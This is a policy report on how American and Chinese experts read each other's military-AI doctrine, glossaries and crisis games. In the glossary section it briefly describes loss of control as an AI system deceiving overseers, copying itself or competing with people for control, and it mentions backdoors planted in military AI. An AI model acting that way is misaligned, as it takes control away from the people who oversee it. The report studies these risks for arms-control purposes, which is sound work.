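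Some of the same writers complain that they lack real-world data, particularly on complex air combat and from underwater, where sensors work poorly. They propose collecting more, generating synthetic data and designing algorithms that learn from small samples. Others doubt that officers are ready to use the technology. The PLA has long worried about commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make independent decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises, and AI places new demands on the same people. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College stresses that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must know its limits and settle in advance who is accountable.

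PLA authors also expect AI to cause new mistakes. An enemy could feed a system fake signals, maps or videos, or exploit a hidden backdoor. Even without interference, a commander might end up in what they call an "information cocoon", seeing only the explanations the software offers. Some fear that AI will make errors so unlike human ones that users won't think to look for them. Two contributors to *PLA Daily* concluded that AI may change the fog of war but will not remove it.

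### How Chinese readers interpret American texts

Xiao Qian reads American talk of a technology race and American export controls as an attempt to contain China. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, takes a similar view in Xiao and colleagues. After reviewing American policy since 2016, Lu concludes that the July 2025 measures were meant to keep the United States a technological generation ahead, partly through export controls.

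On military AI, China dislikes the American aim but reads it accurately. In his testimony, Stokes described American efforts to slow China's progress, including semiconductor controls, investment restrictions and sanctions on organisations with ties to the PLA, and called them smart. An American who assured a Chinese colleague that the controls had nothing to do with holding China back would be misinforming them.

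It is harder to tell how far the aim extends. Stokes wanted the United States to place narrow limits on AI for "military and repressive purposes." Chinese critics believe the target is China's development as a whole. The same chip can train a model for a hospital or a missile brigade, so a rule meant to slow the brigade also slows the hospital. A reader in Beijing cannot tell from the rule alone which effect the United States wanted, and talk of a general race encourages the broader interpretation.

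Two Chinese accounts of Directive 3000.09 leave quite different impressions. In June 2026 Qi presented it as a sign that the United States had institutionalised restraint, and found American and Chinese principles "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". He didn't mention that Trump had ordered a rewrite that month. In September the Xinhua dispatch by 谭 relayed a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats had pushed, in the last stage of that month's talks in Geneva, to delete provisions requiring AI weapons to work predictably and reliably and people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The dispatch added that the directive, which contains similar provisions, was under revision.

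Qi understood the published text correctly, but the text had become a weaker guide to what the government would do next. Le Poidevin, reporting on the Geneva talks for Reuters, quoted a senior diplomat who said the American position had hardened over six months and Washington preferred something like guidelines to a binding treaty. But a government can reject an international rule and keep the same rule at home. Chinese readers might conclude that Washington is giving up human review, but there is too little evidence to say whether they would be right until the revised directive appears.

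A more dangerous Chinese reading concerns nuclear weapons. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) explains that, in Beijing's view, American AI could locate China's land- and sea-based launchers, guide precise strikes against them and improve defences against any surviving missiles. Stokes traced this worry to a 2019 Tsinghua paper and thought it might be one reason China is expanding its arsenal.

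American analysts partly share this assessment. In 2024, Stokes considered AI tracking of mobile missiles and submarines still theoretical, but feasible in the medium term and destabilising if it worked. So the Chinese are not obviously wrong about what the technology could do. Neither the directive nor the Political Declaration states whether the United States would use it to disarm China. A promise about human judgement would do little to reassure China, because a person can also order a disarming strike. Similar fears exist about China. Yuan quotes a study reporting that China has put sensors in the oceans and in space, hoping eventually to track American submarines around the world.

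### How American readers interpret Chinese texts

Americans who read intelligentization as a bid for military advantage have good evidence, because Chinese authors describe it that way. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote in 2025 that the strategy is meant to create a new "generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Lu attributes a similar aim to Washington, so each side has understood that the other wants to be ahead. Stokes says Chinese strategists want to use AI to find the weak links in American forces, such as satellite communications and supply systems, so that China could disable those forces without destroying every ship and tank.

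Americans could misread Chinese writing on military AI by mistaking ambitions for achievements. Stokes told the commission in February 2024 that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful AI-enabled autonomy. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage logistics, and many more on education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and cooperating drones. Before the military parade of September 2025, state media advertised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces on show, but a parade can't show what the software does. Yuan nevertheless judges that China is rapidly closing the gap with the United States, so Americans could also be wrong to dismiss the writing as empty talk.

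Wang and colleagues conclude that the PLA's priorities do not differ markedly from those of other militaries, but they think the PLA stands out for its confidence. PLA authors see AI as a rare chance to leapfrog the United States, and they expect China's supply chain for humanoid robots to help.

Wang and colleagues were equally struck by how little they found in the PLA's publications about escalation, AI systems acting beyond human control, or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, all common subjects in Western writing. They suggest these may be blind spots and possible topics for Track 2 talks, but admit they can't explain why there was so little. PLA researchers may not be interested, may discuss these subjects only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian experts.

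Yuan's sources weaken the first of these explanations. Chinese analysts have written that AI could shorten the time for nuclear decisions, produce false assessments from poor data, and leave each side unable to predict the other's systems in a crisis. The articles Yuan cites include a July 2021 *PLA Daily* piece on AI as a key variable in strategic stability, and others from 2022 and 2025 in the international affairs journal *Global Review*.

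The two studies differ largely because they looked in different places. The 2021 article predates the period that Wang and colleagues examined, and *Global Review* was not among their 16 journals. Those journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, where a theory of nuclear crises would be unusual in any country. An American who concluded that Chinese experts ignore escalation would be misreading them. China's strategists may worry about escalation while its weapons engineers mostly work on speed, and the two groups may seldom read each other's work. That would give Americans a different but real reason for concern.

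China's calls for restraint are harder to judge. Americans may suspect that they are a tactic to slow the United States while China catches up. Stokes did not go that far in his testimony, but he called China's policy on lethal autonomous weapons ambiguous, since it leaves China free to field them if the technology matures, and said its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative gave few details. Suspicious readers can point to an episode in February 2025, when one of the PLA's official social media accounts accused Google of endangering the world by loosening its limits on military AI. At the time, *PLA Daily* was regularly publishing articles on AI-enabled kill chains.

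Yet Chinese authors also warn their own side. One article tells Chinese officers to beware of AI hallucinations. Since that warning does nothing to slow the Pentagon, it suggests that at least some of the caution is sincere. But a government can be wary of unreliable tools without being willing to give up effective ones, and the documents offer too little evidence to tell whether the Chinese government would accept limits that took away an advantage.

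### Neither signs at A Coruña

The United States and China both declined to sign a declaration of common principles at the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. Of the 85 countries that took part, 35 signed it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. A commission of experts that informed the summits had recommended a permanent international dialogue and a ban on AI programs ever authorising a nuclear strike.

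Li Chijiang, the arms control official who led the Chinese delegation, called on all countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapons under human control. According to the foreign ministry's account, China would also advance intelligentization, stay out of any AI arms race and maintain "policy transparency". These positions are compatible if China wants a stronger military but not a dominant one, which an American who has read Fu on generational gaps may doubt.

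Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, offered reasons for both refusals. Jin wrote that the United States wants to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy weapons, and that it presents itself as a responsible user of AI while using rules to contain its rivals. China, Jin argued, found the declaration's principles vague and feared that they would entrench Western dominance. But Jin also wrote that China is catching up and needs room to develop and deploy military AI, which is much the same motive Jin criticised in the Americans. Some Chinese writing about the United States thus also expresses the suspicion that a rival's talk of responsibility is tactical.

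Jin named two obstacles that both countries face: rules about secret weapons are hard to verify, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules. These are a journalist's explanations, and neither government necessarily shares them. The refusals alone are weak evidence of intentions, because a state that planned to cheat could have signed an unenforceable declaration, and a state that took its promises seriously might have declined to sign a vague one.

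### What each side discloses

In January 2025 Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution said that American policies were public while the Americans were still waiting for Chinese equivalents. China then published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, a second version of its civilian internet regulator's AI safety framework in September, and a white paper on arms control in November. The white paper describes AI as a new frontier of governance and calls for all countries, especially major powers, to agree on rules for it. None of these documents is known to set out, as Directive 3000.09 does, which officials must review an autonomous weapon and at what stage, so in that respect the Americans are still waiting, despite the promise of transparency at A Coruña.

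American openness has limits too. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the directive's review process for any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still disclosing little about how it applied the policy. A Chinese planner can learn that the review process exists, but not which weapons have passed or failed it.

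Much of what outsiders know about American policy comes from people the Pentagon does not control, such as Vincent, who obtained the internal memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, and Gallego, who raised concerns about the directive in a public letter. Foreign analysts can follow disputes inside the American government almost as they happen, but they have no comparable view of China's. So even if Beijing published a full equivalent of the directive, outsiders would find it harder to learn whether anyone followed it.

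The Chinese record reveals more about technical weaknesses than China's official statements would suggest. If PLA engineers say they lack good underwater data, an American analyst has some reason to expect errors from a Chinese uncrewed submarine. That could matter after a collision, when the analyst must estimate how likely it is that the collision was an accident. The analyst would still need test results to know how often the vehicle fails.

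### Aspiration, propaganda and translation

A published doctrine may describe what a military does, what it hopes to do or what it wants a rival to believe. Wang and colleagues warn that academic articles may not represent PLA practice, and that news reports lean toward propaganda and may omit weaknesses that would embarrass the Communist Party. They had only abstracts or summaries of some articles, because many of the journals did not offer full texts online. They also couldn't tell which articles mattered most, since all were too recent for citation counts to be useful. In such a survey, a junior lecturer's essay could look the same as one that shaped a general's plans. American texts raise a similar problem, since a strategy that promises dominance may be a plan or a message to voters and Congress.

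Translation and retelling also introduce errors. The directive concerns commanders' and operators' judgement over the use of force, but the Xinhua dispatch described something closer to a requirement to rely on human judgement when checking autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A Chinese reader might picture an inspector examining a drone rather than an officer deciding whether to attack. The dispatch also wrongly reports that the Biden administration drew up the directive in 2023, when it reissued a policy from 2012. This error makes a rule that three administrations had kept look like the work of one president, and so easier for the next to discard.

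English translations of Chinese texts can also mislead. Yuan cites the phrase "overtaking on a curve", which Chinese authors use for catching up with the United States through AI. In Chinese it is a common expression, in business as well as military writing, for using a moment of change to pass a competitor, but to an English speaker it may suggest a reckless driver. Chinese authors borrowed the term "kill chain" from the American military, yet it can sound unusually aggressive when it appears in a PLA journal.

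## Written exchanges: memos and parallel glossaries

The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could ask each other what a phrase meant, which someone reading a rival's doctrine in translation can rarely do. They put many of the answers in writing. Before the early rounds they exchanged memos, and later each team compiled its own glossary of AI terms.

### Memos on how AI fails

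At the Brookings webinar of January 2025, Chris Meserole said that each team wrote a memo on how it understood a topic and sent it to the other team before they met. He thought the most useful memos were about failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong.

A state that expects its rival to rush military AI into service has a reason to rush too. A competent memo from that rival makes it hard to keep believing they don't know how AI fails. According to Meserole, the memos helped the teams argue against people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready.

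This is one organiser's recollection, and Meserole didn't name any official who changed course because of a memo. The claim that both teams understood the dangers has some support. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), an interim report issued after nine rounds, lists unpredictability among the risks that experts on both sides wanted the world to watch closely.

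A military can understand a danger and accept it anyway. An engineer may know exactly how a targeting program fails while a superior still wants it in service by next year. A memo can therefore show that a rival knows what to test for without showing that it will run the tests. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl proposed that the two countries go further and draw up a joint list of failure modes and incidents. A government reporting an accident could then describe the fault in terms the other already knew.

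### Why there are two glossaries

Kahl said at the webinar that participants noticed early how much the lack of shared definitions held them back. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the work in 2023, found that everyone agreed on the need to manage AI's risks but not on what those risks were. Some turned out to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI made worse.

The teams set up a terminology working group. According to Tsinghua CISS, they discussed which terms to include at its first meeting, held by video, and agreed that each side would write its own explanations. In April 2024 Brookings announced that the glossary would come out in instalments. Brookings (2024) published the American team's version on 30 August. The Chinese team's version, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), appeared the same month. The two versions have much the same order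 and headings, so a reader can compare them entry by entry.

According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the teams proposed 20 more risk-related terms at the Munich round in February 2025, and each defined nine of them. The Americans added their definitions in March. Both teams then took up "loss of control". The Chinese entry is dated 28 December 2025, and the Americans followed in January 2026. By June each side had issued three reports on terminology, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, the Chinese edition of the study by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026).

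Jeong and Yeo point out in *Preventing Blind Trust* that the two sides have never agreed on a single glossary text. The American team calls the two glossaries parallel and says that official policy will supersede its definitions. Some press reports and speeches have nonetheless described them as one glossary. China Daily wrote of "a shared glossary", and Andrew Forrest of the Minderoo Foundation praised a "common" one.

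The five recognised nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Xiao Qian told the webinar that they published it in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions, and that their success encouraged the American and Chinese experts to attempt something similar for AI. Because governments agreed on the nuclear definitions, diplomats can rely on them in official talks, unlike those in the AI glossaries.

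A joint text can also hide disagreements. Negotiators may reach agreement by choosing loose wording or dropping the terms they most disagree about, and later readers can't easily tell where they did so. Teams that write separately don't have to compromise, so their disagreements stay visible. Dong valued this, and told the webinar that the work was about "understanding why we define things differently".

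A single glossary would also raise the question of whose definitions to use. Dong (2025), in *人工智能的最大风险是什么* ("What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?"), argued that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. In the English text posted by Tsinghua CISS, Dong described having one's own definition accepted as scientific consensus as "a new form of power". Dong saw this competition more as a way to learn about an uncertain technology than as an obstacle. Still, anyone who sees definitions this way has good reason to be careful about adopting a rival's.

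### What the entries include and omit

This table paraphrases four of the entries. The disagreement over meaningful human control needs more space and follows separately.

| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator | No test of what counts as autonomous; a division into acceptable and unacceptable systems |
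| Decision point | A time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision | No exact equivalent; the nearest idea is how a commander decides after receiving an order and grasping a superior's intent |
| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | People can understand how a system works, but openness must not harm national interests |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | A system does not work toward the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

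The Americans took their definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, which describes what a weapon can do and leaves open whether anyone should have it. The Chinese team quoted a paper that China submitted to the United Nations talks in 2022, which sets out which weapons states should ban. Under that paper, an unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it operates without human intervention throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways people cannot predict. China also warned in the paper that broader bans could weaken countries' legitimate defences.

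A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives onto any it finds is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, even if its operator can call it back. China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon excludes this drone because the operator can stop it. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains that a weapon must have all five features in the Chinese definition to fall under the proposed ban, and that China would allow autonomy in anything else as long as people remained involved to an "appropriate" degree. The ban would cover hardly any weapon that a military would want, since few commanders would choose one that they could not stop and that attacked at random. An American who heard that China supported a ban on autonomous weapons might wrongly think it covered this drone.

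The entries on decision points differ less obviously. If an American proposed that a person should approve the use of force at every decision point, the Americans would think of moments that staff officers had marked in a plan. Their Chinese colleagues might think of the whole process by which a commander turns a superior's order into action. Both sides could accept the proposal without agreeing on when a person had to approve the use of force.

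The Chinese team states a limit on transparency that the Americans leave out. The Pentagon also keeps secrets, so the difference may mostly be that the Chinese team is more open about secrecy. Still, Americans should recognise that a Chinese promise of transparency may exclude whatever the government considers sensitive.

The difference over loss of control could matter most in an emergency. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Li Qiang, a professor of military law, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and built one from the ordinary meaning of "control". Under his definition, a system is out of control if it fails to pursue the goals people intended, even if they can still switch it off. The American definition applies only when people can't direct or oversee the system, for instance because it deceives them or copies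 itself. If Beijing reported losing control of an underwater drone, it might mean that the drone had left its route and a crew was on the way to collect it, while Washington might think that nobody could stop the drone.

The Americans also define an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" as one in which governments using AI-enabled forces have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate it, or whether a rival's escalation is intentional. A crisis can meet this definition even if every machine works properly. So an American might call a situation out of control because the governments no longer understood each other, while a Chinese colleague looked for the system that had malfunctioned.

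Li adds two legal tests, which have no counterpart in the American glossary, for deciding when a state is responsible for what an armed group does. A state has "overall control" of a group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as paying or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI systems by analogy.

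The choice between them would matter after an accident. Suppose a drone on patrol strays over a border and fires without orders. Its government had overall control because it equipped the drone and planned the patrol, but it did not have effective control because it never ordered the shot. Two governments that applied different tests could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether one state had attacked the other. Li does not say which test should apply.

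### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners use "meaningful human control" for the idea that a person's role in using a weapon must be more than a formality. The phrase spread partly because it is vague enough for governments with quite different policies to support it. The two teams had to say what they took it to mean.

The American team took its definition from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful. It also requires proper design, testing and training, so that operators can control the weapon effectively.

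The Chinese team notes that the phrase is "not an official military term" and comes from academic papers. The team takes it to mean that people must confirm what a weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, and must not rely entirely on sensors or AI.

The American definition is mostly about what the operator knows and the Chinese one about when the operator steps in, so neither is simply stricter than the other. An officer might approve a hundred strikes an hour, seeing only a map marker and a score for each target. This arguably satisfies the Chinese definition, because a person has confirmed every strike, but the officer knows too little to satisfy the American one. A commander who knows that an area contains no civilians might instead send in a well-tested drone to destroy any radar that switches on there. The Americans could call that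 an informed decision, but it would fall short of the Chinese definition because nobody confirms the target before the drone strikes.

The Chinese glossary is also unclear about what people are supposed to confirm. In its entries on the chain of decision, the AI system identifies the target, checks the identification and confirms that the laws of war allow an attack. A review of the AI's decision comes later, but the team doesn't say whether a person does it. These entries are consistent with meaningful human control if a person then repeats the AI's checks. But an American who read only these entries might conclude that China would let a machine decide whether an attack is legal.

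A Chinese reader would have a different problem with the American entries under the same heading. The Americans copied these entries from a Pentagon manual on targeting. The entries describe how to find, identify and validate a target but don't mention AI, so the reader couldn't tell which of these steps the American military might give to software.

The glossary has had an entry on meaningful human control since 2024, although Jeong and Yeo wrote in October 2025 that the concept was missing from the American side's terminology. Their claim is closer to the truth about official policy, because the Pentagon's directive refers to "appropriate" human judgement instead. The American team lists the directive's phrase separately, so its definition of meaningful human control isn't Pentagon policy, just as the Chinese team's definition isn't PLA policy.

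Dong attributed the differences over the phrase to the two countries' technological traditions, security cultures and perceptions of risk. This may be right, but Dong did not connect any particular tradition to a specific difference. A simpler explanation is that the Americans adopted an existing definition from a think tank while the Chinese team wrote its own.

Sun Chenghao was more concerned with whether control is real. He replied to Sisson that in many systems with a person nominally in or on the loop, the person has little opportunity to intervene, and that a state should be able to demonstrate that its control is genuine. Jeong and Yeo cite a possible example from the war in Gaza, where Israeli operators reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. A review that short may still meet a standard that requires only a person's approval.

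Sun would require different levels of human control for different tasks. He wants a person in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He would let some surveillance and logistics systems gradually operate without one, if they were reliable and people could trace afterwards what they had done. Sun belongs to the group that wrote the Chinese glossary, but the glossary requires people to confirm a target before the strike, which an on-the-loop system would not. Members of the Chinese team may therefore disagree about how much control is enough.

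Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, another participant in the dialogue, asked for a shared definition in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written with Sisson. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that Jiang feared both countries could use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. If both governments promised meaningful human control over armed drones, each might assume that the other meant the same thing by it. A drone strike that followed one country's definition could then look to the other like a broken promise.

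Something similar may already be happening with the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. AsiaOne also cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who observed in February 2026 that both countries nevertheless showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. A leader could make the final decision personally while relying on software to report whether an attack was under way. Both governments could therefore honor the agreement and still give machines very different amounts of influence. Neither government had publicly endorsed Jiang's proposal when the story appeared in September.

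### Whose definitions these are

The Chinese glossary names 14 contributors. Most are academics or CISS staff, but two work at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, and two are retired senior colonels; none is listed as commanding troops. The American glossary credits only "the U.S. experts" in the dialogue, who relied heavily on Pentagon publications, so many of its entries give the military's official vocabulary. The Chinese team also used a military source, a PLA dictionary from 2011, but had to note in several places that a term had no exact Chinese equivalent.

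The glossaries are good evidence of how informed people use words and of which words need care in later talks, but much weaker evidence of what commanders believe. A Chinese captain may never have heard of meaningful human control, and an American captain may know the official definition of a decision point but pay little attention to it at sea. Differences in wording may also not affect decisions, since officers who disagree about the definition of an autonomous weapon might still agree on when to fire one. To find out, researchers would have to give officers from both countries the same cases and compare their decisions.

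The entries can also go out of date. The American definition of an autonomous weapon and the entry on human judgement both come from the 2023 directive that President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to revise.

### Different expectations of artificial general intelligence

Neither the American glossary nor the Chinese glossary of August 2024 has an entry for artificial general intelligence (AGI), although the teams differed over it. At the webinar, Jacquelyn Schneider defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, unlike narrow AI, which might only guide a missile. The moderator, Ryan Hass of Brookings, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive.

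Dong offered two explanations. The first was that Chinese thought treats intelligence as something people build through experience but never complete, while Western thought is more open to the idea of knowledge beyond experience, and so to AGI as an achievable goal. The second was that Chinese start-ups had to earn money quickly, so they added AI to existing businesses, while American investors could wait longer for ambitious research to pay off.

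The other Chinese panellists' remarks make the philosophical explanation less convincing, because they show sharp disagreement among Chinese experts that a shared philosophical tradition can't explain. Lu Chuanying, speaking personally, did not think the methods then in use would lead to AGI, because they produced good text and images but still depended on large amounts of data and computing power. Xiao Qian said that Chinese experts were having a "very fierce debate", and that some scientists strongly believed AGI was coming soon. Dong said that many Chinese experts expected a breakthrough within about five years, though many doubted that large language models were the only way to get there.

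Schneider thought that whether a system really is AGI matters less than whether leaders believe it is, because that belief will determine how far they trust AI with large strategic decisions. One government might let its software choose a response to an attack, while another used equally capable software only to summarise reports. If American officials wrongly assumed that Chinese leaders were sceptical of AI, they could mistake a machine's decision for a deliberate signal from Beijing.

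Her point applies best to decisions about starting or escalating a war. Armed forces delegate smaller decisions for other reasons, above all speed. A navy can let an automatic gun shoot down incoming missiles without believing that the gun is intelligent.

These views date from January 2025, and several quickly became dated. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, a translation of an article for *Foreign Policy*, Xiao (September 2026) reported that Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, co-founder of its competitor Zhipu, had recently spoken in public about AGI, stressing safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Xiao saw the two countries starting to agree at least that AI safety is important. Lu, who had doubted that the methods of early 2025 would lead to AGI, contributed a chapter to the June 2026 study by Xiao and colleagues that compares the Chinese and American paths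 toward AGI.

Chinese official language has changed too. Li's entry on loss of control quotes the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, which does not rule out a sudden leap in which AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. Any American who still thinks of China as sceptical about AGI is relying on an old impression. But company founders and civilian regulators don't command military forces, and there is little public evidence of what military leaders in either country expect from AGI or would let it decide.

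## Joint scenarios and games played by American and Chinese experts

Experts who agree on what an autonomous weapon is can still disagree about how to respond when such a weapon sinks a patrol boat. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams also worked through invented crises, first in discussion and later in games. American and Chinese experts have done the same in other unofficial talks, and published accounts of some of these talks give more detail about what the players got wrong.

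### From hypotheticals to mixed teams

Jacquelyn Schneider, who wrote many of the scenarios, told the Brookings webinar of January 2025 that the teams began with simple hypotheticals, which she called "one-dimensional". One might ask only what a government should do if a rival's drone sank one of its boats. Over the years, the scenarios covered accidents with AI-enabled conventional weapons, disinformation, whole military campaigns and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons. Schneider recalled that nuclear use came up in the very first attempt and that she wondered whether the group was ready for it, but participants were able to discuss a nuclear crisis if it was fictional.

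The Americans and the Chinese took turns writing the scenarios. When the two groups could meet in person, they moved on to games in which Americans and Chinese sat on the same team. The players faced a conventional war that a mistake by an AI-enabled system threatened to escalate.

Schneider gave no dates for these stages. Games only partly replaced discussion, since the November 2025 round in Dubai still included scenario cases. Lu Chuanying, who took part in the games, was most impressed by the discussion, because people with very different backgrounds took on different roles and argued about what each would do.

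### Why the country at fault has no name

Schneider wrote the accidents so that nobody could tell whether China or the United States was at fault. She wanted the players to see that either country could have caused them and that neither would want them to happen. Naming the country responsible would make this harder. If asked why a Chinese drone had killed American sailors, a Chinese academic would have to defend Chinese engineers or criticise them in front of foreigners. The same academic could freely say that an imaginary country had tested its drone badly.

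Mixed teams serve a similar purpose. Schneider said that she used these games to explore dangers the two countries share, though a designer can also build a game around competition. On a mixed team, nobody can win for their own government, and players have to explain their reasoning to someone who may not share their assumptions. For example, an American might suggest jamming a satellite as a mild warning, and a Chinese teammate might reply that the satellite also serves nuclear forces, so the rival could mistake the jamming for the start of a nuclear attack. An all-American team might discover this only after jamming the satellite.

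Schneider said that taking turns writing scenarios forced each side to work out which dangers it wanted to discuss, and showed the other side what it feared most. She found the differences between the proposals especially revealing. For example, if the Americans kept proposing scenarios about drones that fire by mistake, while the Chinese kept proposing ones about software that finds hidden missile launchers, the teams would learn something about each other's priorities even if they never played the scenarios. She didn't say what the two sides had actually proposed.

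However, the scenarios a team proposes are an imperfect guide to what it fears. A team might leave out the scenario that worries it most because working through it would expose a weakness. It might also choose a scenario mainly because the other country would come out of it badly.

### What the participants have and have not disclosed

The clearest finding from the Brookings–Tsinghua games is a shared fear of losing control. Lu recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of hand, and that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop. The games also gave Lu a better sense of how AI would give a commander better information much faster, but add uncertainties that could lead to escalation. Lu concluded that countries should hold back in developing and using military AI, and that they urgently needed common rules.

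This agreement may be weaker than it sounds. Experts can easily say they want to stay in control, and few would say the opposite in front of foreigners. The two teams' glossaries also define loss of control differently, so players who all fear it could still disagree about whether it had happened.

Schneider said the games had also revealed where the two sides disagreed and "where we misperceive each other", but she gave no examples. Neither Brookings nor CISS, whose dialogue is the longest-running on the subject, appears to have published the texts of the scenarios, the players' moves or a list of the misperceptions. Some differences from the dialogue are public, such as how the two sides understand meaningful human control and what they expect of AGI, but no participant has said that a game revealed them.

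### The talks in Thailand

In May 2024, around the time that American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, experts from the two countries met in Thailand as part of a series of unofficial talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* quotes two of the Americans: Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked to remain anonymous.

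The former official described a role-play from the group's talks. A weapon belonging to one of two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The side at fault had to show that an algorithm had gone wrong and that the attack was unintended. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the American–Chinese one. The official thought that a country could prove such an accident only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on making its technology transparent.

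Fearon's theory leads to much the same conclusion, but in the role-play people with government experience reached it by trying to explain an accident themselves. They were still only predicting how governments would react, and a real government might be more or less trusting than they expected. The official called the exercise "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had wanted to discuss broad principles and now saw they would have to go into detail. This is an American's impression, and the article quotes no Chinese participant.

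The group also clashed over how safe a weapon needs to be. The former official recalled a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level". When the Americans asked whether he really considered a 25% risk of an accident acceptable, he asked what harm that would do and suggested "One dead American?" The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking, but called the exchange "pretty contentious".

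Neither percentage means much without a stated time period or number of missions. A 25 percent chance of an accident over a weapon's service life might be tolerable, while the same chance on every mission would make the weapon useless. The two sides may have been arguing about different measures of risk. An American who took the remark seriously would still have left with a poor opinion of Chinese safety standards.

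The role-play left a practical problem for later meetings, because neither country would let the other lead an investigation into its weapons. The former official asked how a country could trust that its rival had found the cause of an accident and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finalise standards for testing military AI, including guidelines for investigating incidents. They had consulted Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

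*Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in December 2024, resulted from nearly two years of unofficial talks among American, Chinese and other experts. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, had earlier convened a two-year consultation with a similar mix of people, which produced its *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems*. Both documents probably came from the series of talks held in Thailand. Shanahan recalled that the group had worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct before it turned to testing, although DefenseScoop did not name the organiser. If the connection is right, this is the best public example of later talks taking up a friction point that a joint exercise had identified.

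The talks behind the CNAS paper also included Russians, in an international delegation with Europeans and Asians, but the paper doesn't test how Russia and NATO members would interpret each other's accidents. Exercises built around the United States and China can't show how India and Pakistan would respond to a malfunction on their border.

### Misreadings in older crisis games

The most detailed public account of misreadings in American–Chinese games is in *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024), and it does not concern AI. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, directed a project on crisis prevention with Iain Johnston of Harvard and Chinese partners. Its unofficial discussions ran from 2006 to 2019, and participants also played through simulated crises. The book describes several occasions when one side's action meant something quite different to the other.

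| Action | What the side taking it meant or knew | How the other side saw it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States moves an aircraft carrier away from the centre of a crisis | A step to reduce tension | An escalation that puts the carrier out of reach of Chinese missiles while its aircraft can still reach the fight |
| China issues warnings or a deadline but moves few forces | A signal that military action may follow | Cheap talk |
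| China uses coast guard or militia vessels instead of warships | A restrained use of force | An aggressive tactic that is hard to deter, and that some American players wanted to punish more severely |
| A Japanese ship appears that shares its name with a warship used against China in the 1930s | The Americans did not know about the name | An insult that made the Chinese players angrier and less flexible |

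The examples of the carrier and the ship's name each come from a single game. Swaine presents the other two as tendencies that the simulations suggested, without saying how many games he drew on or how often players made each mistake. The examples show that well-informed people can make these mistakes, but not how often they do.

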